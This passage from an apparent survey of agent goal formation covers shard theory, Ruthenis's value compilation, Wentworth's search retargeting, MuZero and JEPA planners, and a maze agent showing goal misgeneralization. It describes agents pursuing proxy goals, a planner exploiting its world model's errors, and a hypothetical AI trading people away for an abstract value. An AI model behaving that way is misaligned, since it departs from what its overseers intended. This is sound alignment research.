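- The network should contain several goals that are active in different contexts. Turner's example is an agent trained in mazes where the exit is red and always in the right half. It might learn to go right and also to go to red things, and pursue either one competently when only one is possible.
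- Its training history should help to predict which goal will be active. A goal should have most influence in situations like those in which reward strengthened it.
- Each goal should consist of smaller circuits that researchers can change separately. Editing one might weaken the agent's pursuit of red things without removing it, and should leave "go right" largely intact.

A network could be organised differently and still behave in context-dependent ways. It might first identify its situation and then compute a single action, without any competition between influences. Or its circuits might be so entangled that any edit affecting one goal would disturb the others. Ablation and resampling can help distinguish these designs. Turner's team later used such methods on a maze-solving agent and invited people to forecast the results before publishing them.

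It is harder to say what would count as finding a shard. Sceptics have asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function limited to one context, or something else. Turner hoped that the maze project would lead to a more mechanistic definition, but *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of a maze-solving network, still describes the definition as an open question. Without a definition, a researcher who finds a circuit that affects one goal more than another has to decide how large the difference must be for the circuit to count as a shard.

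### Does it predict anything new?

Some readers of the original post wondered whether it had only redescribed an ordinary learned value network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has a network that evaluates board positions. Neural networks often learn different responses for different inputs, so it would be unsurprising if that network relied on different features in different positions, which raises the question of what calling those features shards adds.

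This objection works against the general claim that values depend on context. It is weaker against the claims about separable goals and training history, because an entangled network could be just as sensitive to context even if those claims were false of it. Turner also distinguishes shards from a collection of shallow statistical rules. In the theory, simple rules link together and gradually build up planning, as in the juice story.

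Pope acknowledged on AXRP that most of the theory's successes so far concern facts people already knew. For example, many people would ruin expensive shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few would donate the price of the shoes to save a distant one. Pope and Turner explain that most rewards for helping children come from face-to-face encounters, so the relevant shard is strongest there. Explanations like this are easy to produce after the fact. To show that the theory can't explain everything, Pope and Turner imagine a world where tall sunflowers make people timid, and say they could point to no past rewards that would account for it. Pope also predicted that machine learning systems which pursue roughly the same thing in every context will turn out not to be useful.

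Innate behaviour fits the theory less well. Rats deprived of salt are drawn to cues for extremely salty water, and mothers of some species care for their first young immediately after birth. Turner conceded that built-in mechanisms explain these facts better than learning from reward does. Critics have also cited evidence that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner replied that genes could influence how a brain learns without specifying what it will value, much as mathematical ability can be heritable although evolution never encoded mathematics. These findings weaken the human evidence that inspired the theory, but they don't count directly against shards in artificial networks, which usually start from random weights.

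As developers train an agent on more varied tasks, fewer proxies for reward match it on all of them. Training might therefore favour agents that represent reward and pursue it directly over agents that value many separate things, such as juice. One reply is that developers can notice this and change the training. The counter-reply is that they would judge the result by some second measure, and would then be selecting for agents that do well on both reward and that measure.

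### Older ideas about competing actions

Much of shard theory resembles earlier work. In one account of the lamprey, a jawless fish, separate brain regions propose actions such as fleeing or tracking prey. Each sends a signal whose strength reflects how valuable its action currently is. The signals go to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, which block every action by default. The striatum selects the action with the strongest signal, and the basal ganglia then stop blocking it. Some psychological models also describe the mind as subagents that send competing bids to a selection mechanism, which learns from experience which subagents to favour. Critics complain that the new vocabulary hides these connections and makes the existing research harder to find.

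The criticism of the vocabulary seems fair, but the overlap doesn't make the theory wrong. Some readers took the match with the lamprey as support for it. But the lamprey's regions propose actions, whereas the more developed shards favour plans according to their predicted outcomes. Shards also come from past reward, while models of subagents often allow for built-in drives.

In neuroscience, Chericoni, Fine and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour directed at changing goals as a blend of goals, and choice as a shift in the weights given to each goal's separate control policy. This resembles the activations in the juice example, where one goal's weight rose when the pouch came into view. Their work is not evidence for or against the idea that reward creates those policies in the way Pope and Turner suggest.

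### The missing middle

The juice example begins with simple rules such as "if a pouch is in view, reach for it". *Shard Theory*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where Pope and Turner published, describes shards in large networks that may be sophisticated enough to model as players in negotiation games. Critics have asked how the simple rules develop into such shards. The original question was how a collection of heuristics becomes something like a rational agent, and if each shard becomes a rational agent, the same question applies to every shard.

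Turner agreed that the gap was substantial but thought it was smaller than the critics suggested, because the juice story does explain how reflexes might develop into crude planning. Turner also guesses that even advanced shards share one world model, so they wouldn't be complete agents. A shard that influences long-term plans could also gain power over a rival by keeping the agent away from situations that activate the rival, as with the hidden Oreos. The rival would then get no further reinforcement, while the planning shard would continue to grow.

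It is unclear where that process would end. Pope once expected shards to make every trade that benefited them all, which would make the whole agent look much like a maximiser of a single utility function, but later doubted this. To agree on such trades, the shards would have to anticipate how active each shard would be in every context the agent might meet, and the number of possibilities probably grows exponentially. The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a different route, in which a general planner gradually absorbs the heuristics.

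## A general search procedure that takes over from heuristics

In *Value Formation*, posted in November 2022, Ruthenis tries to explain how a bundle of simple rules becomes an agent that plans for general goals. The post describes the parts such an agent would have, what passes between them, and how training would change the connections, so it is more explicit about coupling than the other theories. It has no experiments behind it, so its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions.

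### The parts of the model

The world model is a causal graph, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. A variable can be as concrete as "there is a spider here". At each step the agent uses its observations to infer as many of the other variables as it can.

A heuristic reads a small part of this graph and recommends actions. In simplified notation, heuristic i is a function

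$$h_i : M_i \rightarrow A_i$$

where M_i is the part of the world model it reads and A_i is the set of actions it can recommend. Each heuristic also has an activation strength, a number for how hard it pushes in the current situation. Ruthenis assumes that this number grows as some variable moves away from the value the heuristic tends to maintain. The strengths needn't share a scale. A heuristic whose strength ranges from 0 to 10 will always lose to one that ranges from 30 to 500.

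The last part is general-purpose search. It takes the world model M and a problem, which consists of some variables x and their target values x\*. It returns the actions a whose predicted result comes closest to the target:

$$\text{search}(M, x^*) = \arg\min_a \; \text{distance}\big(x_M(a),\, x^*\big)$$

Here x_M(a) is the value of x that the world model predicts after a. The search is a planner that accepts many goals. In the corridor, the same procedure would return "right, right" for the goal "be at the cheese" and "left" for "be at the crumb". It optimises within the world model, so errors in that model make its plans worse in reality.

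Ruthenis starts with an agent whose heuristics already earn, say, half of the possible reward, in an environment too complex for fixed rules to do much better. Training then starts to build a general search procedure. Ruthenis also assumes that training is greedy, meaning it makes only small changes that immediately improve performance.

### Two shared interfaces

At first, each heuristic would have its own knowledge. One circuit might detect cats and another mice. But the presence of a cat changes the probability that a mouse is nearby, so pooling the information gives better predictions. Ruthenis's earlier post *Convergence Towards World-Models* gives another reason for agents to develop a world model. The more steps lie between an agent's actions and its reward, the more variables interfere, and the less the agent can achieve by reacting to raw observations.

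The second interface handles relations between heuristics. Two heuristics may recommend actions that undermine each other, or one may need to respond whenever another does, which is easier if it copies the other's signal instead of repeating its calculations. Both problems can be solved by a shared channel to which each heuristic writes its activation strength. Some rule then turns the strengths into actions, much as shards bid for plans.

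Nothing similar pushes the heuristics' internal calculations to become readable. The rest of the network uses only the heuristics' outputs, so the calculations can take any form that works. Making one heuristic readable would take many training updates, and each of the others would need its own. Turner, commenting on the post, expected somewhat more order because training tends to favour compact networks, which shouldn't contain five heuristics that each compute in a slightly different way whether the far side of a room is reachable. Ruthenis agreed that heuristics would share machinery, but replied that looking inside one still wouldn't show what it was for.

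If this is right, researchers should start with the interfaces, as Ruthenis argues in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*. Someone who decodes a data format can read every message that uses it, whereas decoding one heuristic helps little with the next. Edits to an interface should also have fewer side effects. One commenter doubted that networks would have such clean boundaries, and pointed to a function in the MySQL database that has grown over 20 years to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Another replied that comments in the code divide even this function into five phases. A trained network might likewise have boundaries that are hard to spot.

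### How heuristics influence the search

Ruthenis thinks greedy training wouldn't give the search reward as its goal, because connecting the search to the agent's existing heuristics helps immediately. The world model may have no variable for whatever determines reward, just as Stone Age humans had no concept of genes. Even if it has one, building an objective around it could take many updates, and the search would contribute nothing in the meantime. The agent would also lose much of what its heuristics have learned, because that knowledge exists only as tendencies to act.

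Ruthenis describes three forms this connection could take, and expects all of them to occur. Imagine someone camping alone in a forest:

- **Setting the problem.** The camper hears crunching noises at night. A heuristic raises the alarm and gives the search a new problem, which is to work out where a predator could attack from.
- **Biasing the process.** The camper is afraid of the dense trees to the north. When they plan the next day's walk, routes through those trees never come to mind, even if one is the shortest.
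- **Overriding the output.** Something moves beside the tent and the camper jumps back, whatever they had been planning to do.

A researcher who could read an agent's goal, plans and actions could tell how a heuristic affects its search. If the heuristic sets the problem that the search solves, the goal changes. If it biases the search itself, the goal stays the same but certain plans are missing. If it overrides the search's output, the action departs from the plan.

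### From many heuristics to one objective

At this stage the search receives the heuristics' signals but not the reasons for them. Ruthenis argues that training would make the search better at working out those reasons, because this is quicker than making each heuristic readable. The search could record when a heuristic activates and what happens next. It could also feed the heuristics imagined situations and observe how they respond.

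Similarly, the camper can think about past alarms and turn an unexplained urge into a rule, "be on guard when you hear crunching at night". They can then use the rule in advance, for instance by not camping beside a noisy waterfall, or teach it to a child. They can also infer that the rule's purpose is to avoid an ambush, and then watch for strange smells as well. Ruthenis expects the search to repeat this step, treating each inferred goal as a clue to a broader one. "Avoid ambushes" and "run from fights you can't win" might both become "avoid death".

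In what Ruthenis calls value compilation, the search procedure replaces several heuristics with a single goal. Suppose an agent looks after a greenhouse. One heuristic keeps the heater at a setting that adds 4 degrees, and another keeps the lamps at a setting that adds 3. When it is 13 degrees outside in winter, the greenhouse stays at 20. The search detects that both heuristics affect the temperature and replaces them with the goal "keep the greenhouse at 20 degrees".

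| Situation | Heater | Lamps | Greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter (13°), original heuristics | +4 | +3 | 20° |
| Spring (16°), original heuristics | +4 | +3 | 23° |
| Spring (16°), compiled goal | +4 | 0 | 20° |

If temperature is what matters, the compiled goal handles the spring weather better. But if the agent earned its reward for growing plants, and the plants need the lamps, pursuing the compiled goal will kill them. In Ruthenis's model, the agent stops caring about the original goals once it has compiled them, so it has no remaining goal that would keep the lamps on.

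When two goals have no common result, the search keeps both and trades them off according to their activation strengths. If one goal always loses, the search may split it into earlier goals and combine those differently. For example, someone whose wish to smoke conflicts with their health might realise that they wanted to relax and to feel cool, and find another way to do both.

The order of these steps can affect the outcome. Suppose someone enjoys looking at pictures of spiders and reading about them, but fears them up close. In a country with few spiders, they might conclude that they like spiders. If they then moved somewhere with many, they might revise this to liking spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. Had all three reactions been equally active from the start, they might have concluded that spiders are interesting but frightening. Ruthenis thinks the order might matter less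 for an AI system whose weights no longer change, because its original heuristics would remain intact and it could undo a bad compilation. In people, the new value gets reinforced and the original heuristics fade.

### Would training produce this?

Turner praised the post but objected to several of its main steps. One objection was that the post relies too much on claims about what training selects for. Ruthenis answered that the argument follows small improvements from one point to the next. This is true of the part about interfaces, but Ruthenis also defended compilation by arguing that an agent that maximised reward would be an excellent design because it could build any heuristics it needed. The quality of a design doesn't show that small improvements lead to it.

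A comment on *The Plan* (2025), an annual research update by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, roughly estimates how much it matters whether parts of a solution are useful before the whole is complete. If a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing until all are in place, the number of updates needed to find it grows like e^(1000c), where c depends on the training method. If training can assemble the solution from useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the number grows like e^(50c). With c set to 0.1 for illustration, these figures are about 10⁴³ and 148. A general search can therefore develop only if partial versions of it are already useful. Turner thinks they are, and that the search probably grows out of heuristics that control bits of planning machinery. Ruthenis also considers this plausible.

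Compilation also needs heuristics that are easy to summarise. Ruthenis relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world divides into concepts that many kinds of mind would find useful. Each heuristic would then deal with one such concept or a few related ones. The post's example was a heuristic for winning at chess, and Turner asked whether a single heuristic could cover the whole game. Ruthenis conceded it would take many. The search would then have to infer "win at chess" from a large number of narrower rules, with no way to check that it had inferred the right goal.

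Ruthenis and Turner disagree most about coherence. Ruthenis argues that an agent with shifting goals undoes its own work, and that others can exploit it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Ruthenis adds that consulting a long list of rules is slow and that narrow rules fail in unfamiliar places. Turner doesn't think the theorems about coherent choice imply a single objective that the agent maximises everywhere. An agent could instead use a utility function to weigh particular trade-offs, such as diamonds against ice cream. Ruthenis accepts that the values for diamonds and ice cream might never merge and that an agent might settle for a good enough plan, but expects a very capable agent to find extremely good plans with little effort.

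Turner also saw no reason for heuristics to lose control to the search, since more general versions of them could keep steering it. In reply, Ruthenis imagined a camper who is almost certain that a forest has no predators, and so dismisses their alarm at crunching noises. This example seems weak because the camper still wants to avoid being eaten. It shows that explicit knowledge can correct a belief built into a heuristic, but not that the search would override a motive.

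This matters to anyone hoping to train an AI system to care about people. Ruthenis describes a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows, decides that he really values status, and would happily swap the cars and pillows for a yacht and champagne. An AI system might similarly come to regard people as one instance of something more abstract, and trade them away. Turner doubted this, because a value circuit that favours people wouldn't support plans in which they die. Ruthenis concluded that shaping an agent's early values was unlikely to work, and suggested erasing the heuristics and connecting the search directly to a goal that humans choose. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) avoids the problem by aiming for a readable world model with no agent attached.

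### Retargeting the search

Wentworth had proposed connecting the search to a chosen goal a few months before Ruthenis's post, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The proposal assumes that an AI system has developed a general search procedure and an internal concept of something we would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both, then rewrite the search's goal input to point to the concept. They would no longer have to hope that training had produced the right goal, though they would still have to choose one.

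Wentworth expects such an input to exist because search works by solving smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route finder may first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A network that reuses one procedure for both needs some way to pass it the destination. Many shortcuts also work for more than one goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to a target ignores the walls but is a useful guide wherever the target is.

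Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was less optimistic, because a network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and its skill would depend mostly on which plans it generated. If the corridor agent generated only plans that end at the cheese, changing its goal to "crumb" would still leave its search choosing among routes to the cheese. Another commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program with specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. Those methods would be little help if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

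Wentworth replied that the search could generate new shortcuts for a new goal, and that researchers would need to change only the overall goal while the search would set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that retargeting might work on a system built like that, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

For retargeting to work in a particular network, all of the following would have to be true:

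- The network contains a search that chooses plans by their predicted results, and those plans largely determine its actions.
- Researchers can change the goal without changing the agent's beliefs. Replacing "go to the cheese" mustn't alter where the agent represents the cheese.
- The search can generate good plans for the new goal.
- The new goal exists inside the network in a form that the search can use. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) treats this as a separate problem from finding the goal input. *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) warns that the network's concept of what we care about could be very fuzzy.
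- The edit changes the overall goal, and nothing changes it back. In Ruthenis's model the heuristics help to set the search's problem, so they could overwrite the edit, which is a reason to erase them first.

At the end of 2025, Wentworth still planned to retarget the search, and thought the main bottleneck was a better understanding of natural abstractions. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours.

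*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested the idea on a model-free agent with about 5 million weights. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft that rewards many achievements. The author trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but no more accurate than probes trained on the raw observations, because the best next step is often obvious from the agent's situation. Adding the probe directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

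Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent perform as well as the retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two goals at once generally made the agent pursue both.

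The author interprets these weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, which the extra training may simply have strengthened. This fits the early stage of Ruthenis's model, before the search takes over, better than it fits Wentworth's proposal. The transplanted weights came from 50 million further steps of training on the new reward, so they don't show that the original agent had an editable goal input. The failed probes don't rule one out either, since the agent might represent its goals in a nonlinear form or have goals that the author didn't test for. Editing activations worked better in a maze-solving agent, which researchers could partly redirect by changing its representation of where the cheese was.

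## Agents built from separate modules

Retargeting requires researchers to find a search and its goal input inside a trained network. For some agents, this is unnecessary because the designers wrote the search themselves and trained a separate function for each job it needs. The code shows which part predicts, which part evaluates, and how both affect the action. Researchers can then check whether each part contains what its name suggests.

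### MuZero's three functions

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without receiving the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe its three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function h turns observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy p and a value v. So g contains the transition model, v is a value function, and the planner is a hand-written tree search that calls h, g and f.

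Training takes a stretch of real play and applies g five times, using the actions the agent took. It then adjusts the functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match the returns that followed, and the predicted policies match the search's choices. Nothing else constrains the hidden state, so it needn't resemble the board or contain enough information to redraw it, and it can omit anything that doesn't help with these predictions.

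### One step of the search

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows a path of imagined actions, adds one new state at the end, and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. At each state, it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) + c \, P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q̄ is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability the learned policy assigns to the action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is about 1.25 in a small search. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried.

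In the corridor example, the agent is on B, with the crumb to its left and the cheese two squares to its right. Suppose the learned policy gives left a higher probability than right, and the search has tried left 11 times and right once. On the one try to the right, f gave square C a value of 6 instead of the correct 9, so the estimate for right was −1 + 6 = 5. The lowest value in the tree is 0.

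| Move | P | Visits | Average value | Rescaled value | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 11 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.65 |

The search goes right to C and, we'll assume, right again to the cheese. The dynamics function predicts a reward of 9, and the prediction function gives the new state a value of 0 because the episode is over. The path is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the average for right rises to (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. Looking one step further has partly corrected the error in the value function.

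MuZero chooses its action by visit counts rather than values. If the search stopped here and MuZero chose in proportion to visits, it would go left 11 times out of 13, although it now rates right at 6.5 and left at 3. More simulations would give right a larger share of the visits. Until then, the learned policy biases the outcome, much as the camper's fear of the dense trees did in Ruthenis's example.

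### LeCun's proposed architecture

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a more general agent with six modules (LeCun, 2022). The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module computes the agent's "discomfort", the actor looks for the best sequence of actions, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

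Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe a cost module with two parts, an intrinsic cost that never changes and a trainable critic that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost, and adjust its plan accordingly.

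The configurator makes the agent's goals depend on context by design. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of an agent that needs something to drive in a nail. The configurator would set perception to look for heavy, solid objects, and set the cost module to judge whether an object is near and easy to wield. This resembles a shard that activates in certain situations, except that one module does the switching and no shards compete.

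According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, every module in LeCun's proposed agent except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a trained neural network. A forum discussion, *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, raised the question of whether the trainable modules could become mesa-optimizers. Nothing in the diagram rules this out, since a module called "critic" could contain its own search.

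### Planners that refine a sequence of actions

Some planners from 2026 implement part of this design. They use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of world model that predicts the next representation of a scene instead of the next image. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, combined two such models with a learned planner called RP1. RP1 starts with a blank plan and repeats three steps:

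1. The world model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts where the plan will lead.
2. A critic estimates how far that end state is from the goal, in time steps.
3. A small network revises the whole sequence of actions, using the estimate and how it would change with each action.

RP1 needed 9 of these predictions per decision. The strongest standard method, which samples many plans and concentrates on the best, used 9,000.

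The experiments also show the effect of changing only the evaluation. In one task, an agent had to pass through a doorway to reach the next room, so two points on either side of the wall could be close together but a long walk apart. When the standard method rated plans by the distance between the predicted and goal representations, it reached goals 100 steps away in 13% of trials. With the same world model and search, but with the critic rating the plans, it succeeded in 73% of trials, and RP1 succeeded in 99%.

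Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction alone can't make such distances reliable. Suppose a perfect world model represents the agent's position as (0, 0) and two goals as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Someone could multiply the first coordinate by 10 throughout the model and adjust its calculations to match. The predictions would still be perfect, but the first goal would be 10 times as far away as the second, so even a perfect world model doesn't determine how to rate the states it predicts.

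Destrade, Bounou, LeCun and colleagues (2026) tried building the value function into the representation. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, they trained the encoder so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. Their best version, which allows the distance from X to Y to differ from the distance from Y to X, succeeded in 71% of trials on one task, compared with 55% for the best model trained only to predict. In mazes, the figures were 63% and 54%. They expect the values to be less accurate for distant goals, because there is less training data for those.

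A planner can also exploit its world model's mistakes. In a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, one of Sommer and Schilling's world models predicted that the cube would stick to the arm even when the grasp missed. Retraining the world model on the planner's attempts and then retraining the planner raised the success rate from 92.7% to 95.0%. Doing nothing succeeded 56% of the time, so both figures make the planner look better than it is.

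### Where the value function belongs

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the value function is separate from the world model, both in people and in designs such as LeCun's. He places the brain's world model in the cortex and its value function in the striatum. A person's world model may include a description of their values, just as it includes a description of their arm, but that description is separate from the values themselves. If he is right, a researcher could find and edit the description without changing what the person pursues.

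The opposing view draws on what Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt called value reinforcement learning. The agent learns a model of its reward in which its values are a latent variable that it infers but never observes. It can then attribute some rewards to causes other than its values. For example, a person might expect heroin to be rewarding but conclude that the drug hacks the reward system, so the reward isn't evidence of what they value. Byrnes thinks the separate-parts view can also explain why someone doesn't want heroin.

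Byrnes's main objection is that something has to connect this variable to decisions. A world model has many latent variables, and it is unclear how one of them would get marked as the value function, or what would happen if none fitted. The defender of the opposing view replied that this part of the model probably has a lot of built-in structure, whose details remain unknown. He or she also conceded that people sometimes do things they know, at that moment, go against their values, so neither their values nor their estimates of them can directly control every decision.

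You can answer Byrnes's question about an engineered agent by reading its code, which specifies which number the search uses. However, modules with separate outputs can still share information. MuZero's hidden state has to contain whatever helps predict value, and in the models of Destrade and colleagues, value is a distance between representations of states.

### Accuracy away from familiar behaviour

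*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared MuZero's predictions with the true results in three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. MuZero's estimates of total reward were almost exact over short sequences of actions, but less accurate for longer sequences and for those the agent was unlikely to choose.

He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model, to isolate what the model contributed. The unguided search partly worked in the pole task but failed completely in the other two. The learned policy had been keeping the search in states where the model was accurate.

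Retargeting an agent would probably make its world model less reliable, because a new goal would probably call for actions that the agent rarely takes, and the model's predictions are worst for those actions. Larger models may have the same problem. *CausalDreamer* (2026) describes a world model trained on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks, whose makers attributed its hallucinations mainly to gaps in the data.

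Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that draws the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go and Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, the drawings stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurry by the twentieth. The drawings were worse in Atari games, where small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout could disappear. Ordinary MuZero is trained without a decoder, so its hidden states may be harder to read.

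The search in Gomoku sometimes continued after the game was over or placed a stone on an occupied point. The drawings of these impossible positions were blurry, but the predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The hidden state can therefore retain information about who won while losing information about where the stones are.

### How much the search contributes

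In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) limited MuZero's search in different ways across eight tasks. They measured performance on a scale from 0% for random play to 100% for the full agent.

| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
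| To produce training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when the policy learns to imitate it. The trained policy often does well without search. Searching only two steps ahead during training also gave reasonable results, even in Go. Of the eight tasks, only Go and Acrobot (swinging a two-link arm upright) benefited strongly from search when the agent was tested. Other tasks that seem to require planning, perhaps even Sokoban, may not need much of it when the agent acts.

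In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's search worked as well as a search with a perfect simulator, even with 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, the gains from longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations.

Performance dropped sharply when Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that examines every action evenly, using a perfect simulator of the game. In Sokoban, for instance, evaluating each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without search. Since the simulator made no mistakes, the problem was probably the value function, which seems to be unreliable for moves the policy would rarely make.

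### Inside DreamerV3 and similar agents

In DreamerV3's world model, an encoder and a recurrent network compress what the agent has seen into a model state, and a dynamics predictor generates later states without new observations (*When in Doubt, Think Slow*, 2024). DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic entirely on these imagined sequences. When the agent acts, the actor chooses each action from the current model state, without using the world model to search for or compare plans.

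Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3 and two other systems on simple control tasks. They gave each model a sequence of actions and compared the state it predicted with the state its encoder produced after the same actions in the real environment. A perfect match scores 100%. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, DreamerV3 scored 95% after 10 steps when given exact positions and speeds, but 64% when given images. For TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with its world model, the scores were 97% and 30%.

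Agents could earn high rewards despite inaccurate predictions. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy parts and planned with its transition model alone. Versions with accurate predictions performed as well as before. The image-based versions did much worse in two tasks where their predictions were poor, so the removed parts had been compensating for those predictions. They present these results as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate world model, not as evidence that all such models fail.

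Part of the problem was speed, which a single image doesn't show. Probes recovered positions well from the models' states but speeds less accurately, especially in models trained on images. Supplying the true speeds raised TD-MPC2's score from 30% to 81% but hardly changed its reward.

Editing these models has had mixed results. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used probes to find the positions of objects in two world models of Atari games. Shifting the activations along the probe directions changed the models' predictions. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which an edit must also produce the intended sequence of later states. DreamerV3 has proved hard to edit in a lasting way. In *RolloutFaith* (2026), none of eleven editing methods gave an improvement distinguishable from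 zero in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. The model may store the relevant information in another form, or its later calculations may undo the edits.

### What a label reveals

A module's label is good evidence of how the module is coupled to the rest of the agent, but weaker evidence of what it represents. We know without an experiment that raising a state's value in MuZero will make the search visit that state more often. But MuZero's value function can be badly wrong about moves the agent rarely makes, and TD-MPC2's transition model can be wrong after ten steps even when the agent performs well.

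The agent's goals are even harder to identify, because several parts influence its choices. In the corridor example, the value function favoured the cheese while the policy favoured the crumb, and the length of the search determined which the agent chose. A researcher who looked only at the value function would have predicted the wrong move after a 13-simulation search. The CoinRun agent's critic and actor conflicted in a similar way. Even when every part has a label, researchers need to test the parts together to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation.

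## A maze-solving agent with two goals

Unlike MuZero, whose code shows which part does what, the agent in this section has no labelled parts. It is an ordinary convolutional network, trained model-free, that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) believed they were the first to pinpoint representations of a goal inside a trained policy network. Later attempts usually start from their work, and many share its main ambiguity, which is whether the representation found is a belief or a motive.

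### The network and the forecasts

Langosco and colleagues trained the network as one of a set of 15 for their work on goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* traces the idea to Hubinger's 2019 suggestion to build a navigation task where a location can stand in for the real goal. The first of the 15 networks was trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, the second with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 2×2 area, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5×5 network.

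The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. At each step, the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each of the four moves and for staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so it chooses each move from the current picture alone. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. After training for 200 million steps, the mouse reliably found the cheese.

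When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Placing the cheese in a larger area during training helps, but Langosco and colleagues found that the agents kept relying on location until that area was quite large.

Before the team published its results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), described the network and invited readers to forecast what the team had found. One question offered three descriptions. The network might have a single mesa-objective that it plans over, several goals that different contexts activate, or something weirder than both. Four commenters gave these probabilities:

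| Commenter | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |

They also disagreed about how easily the mouse could be controlled. Turner asked how likely it was that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations. The answers ranged from 1% to 40%. A few volunteers can't represent the whole field, but their answers show that the results weren't obvious in advance.

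### Which goal the mouse pursues

In some mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner and the mouse doesn't have to choose. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. They also excluded mazes with cheese in the 5×5 training area, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

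A logistic regression did better. It predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese from three features of the maze, and was right in 82.4% of cases that it hadn't been fitted to. The chance of reaching the cheese fell as each of the three distances grew. Dropping one feature at a time shows how much each contributed:

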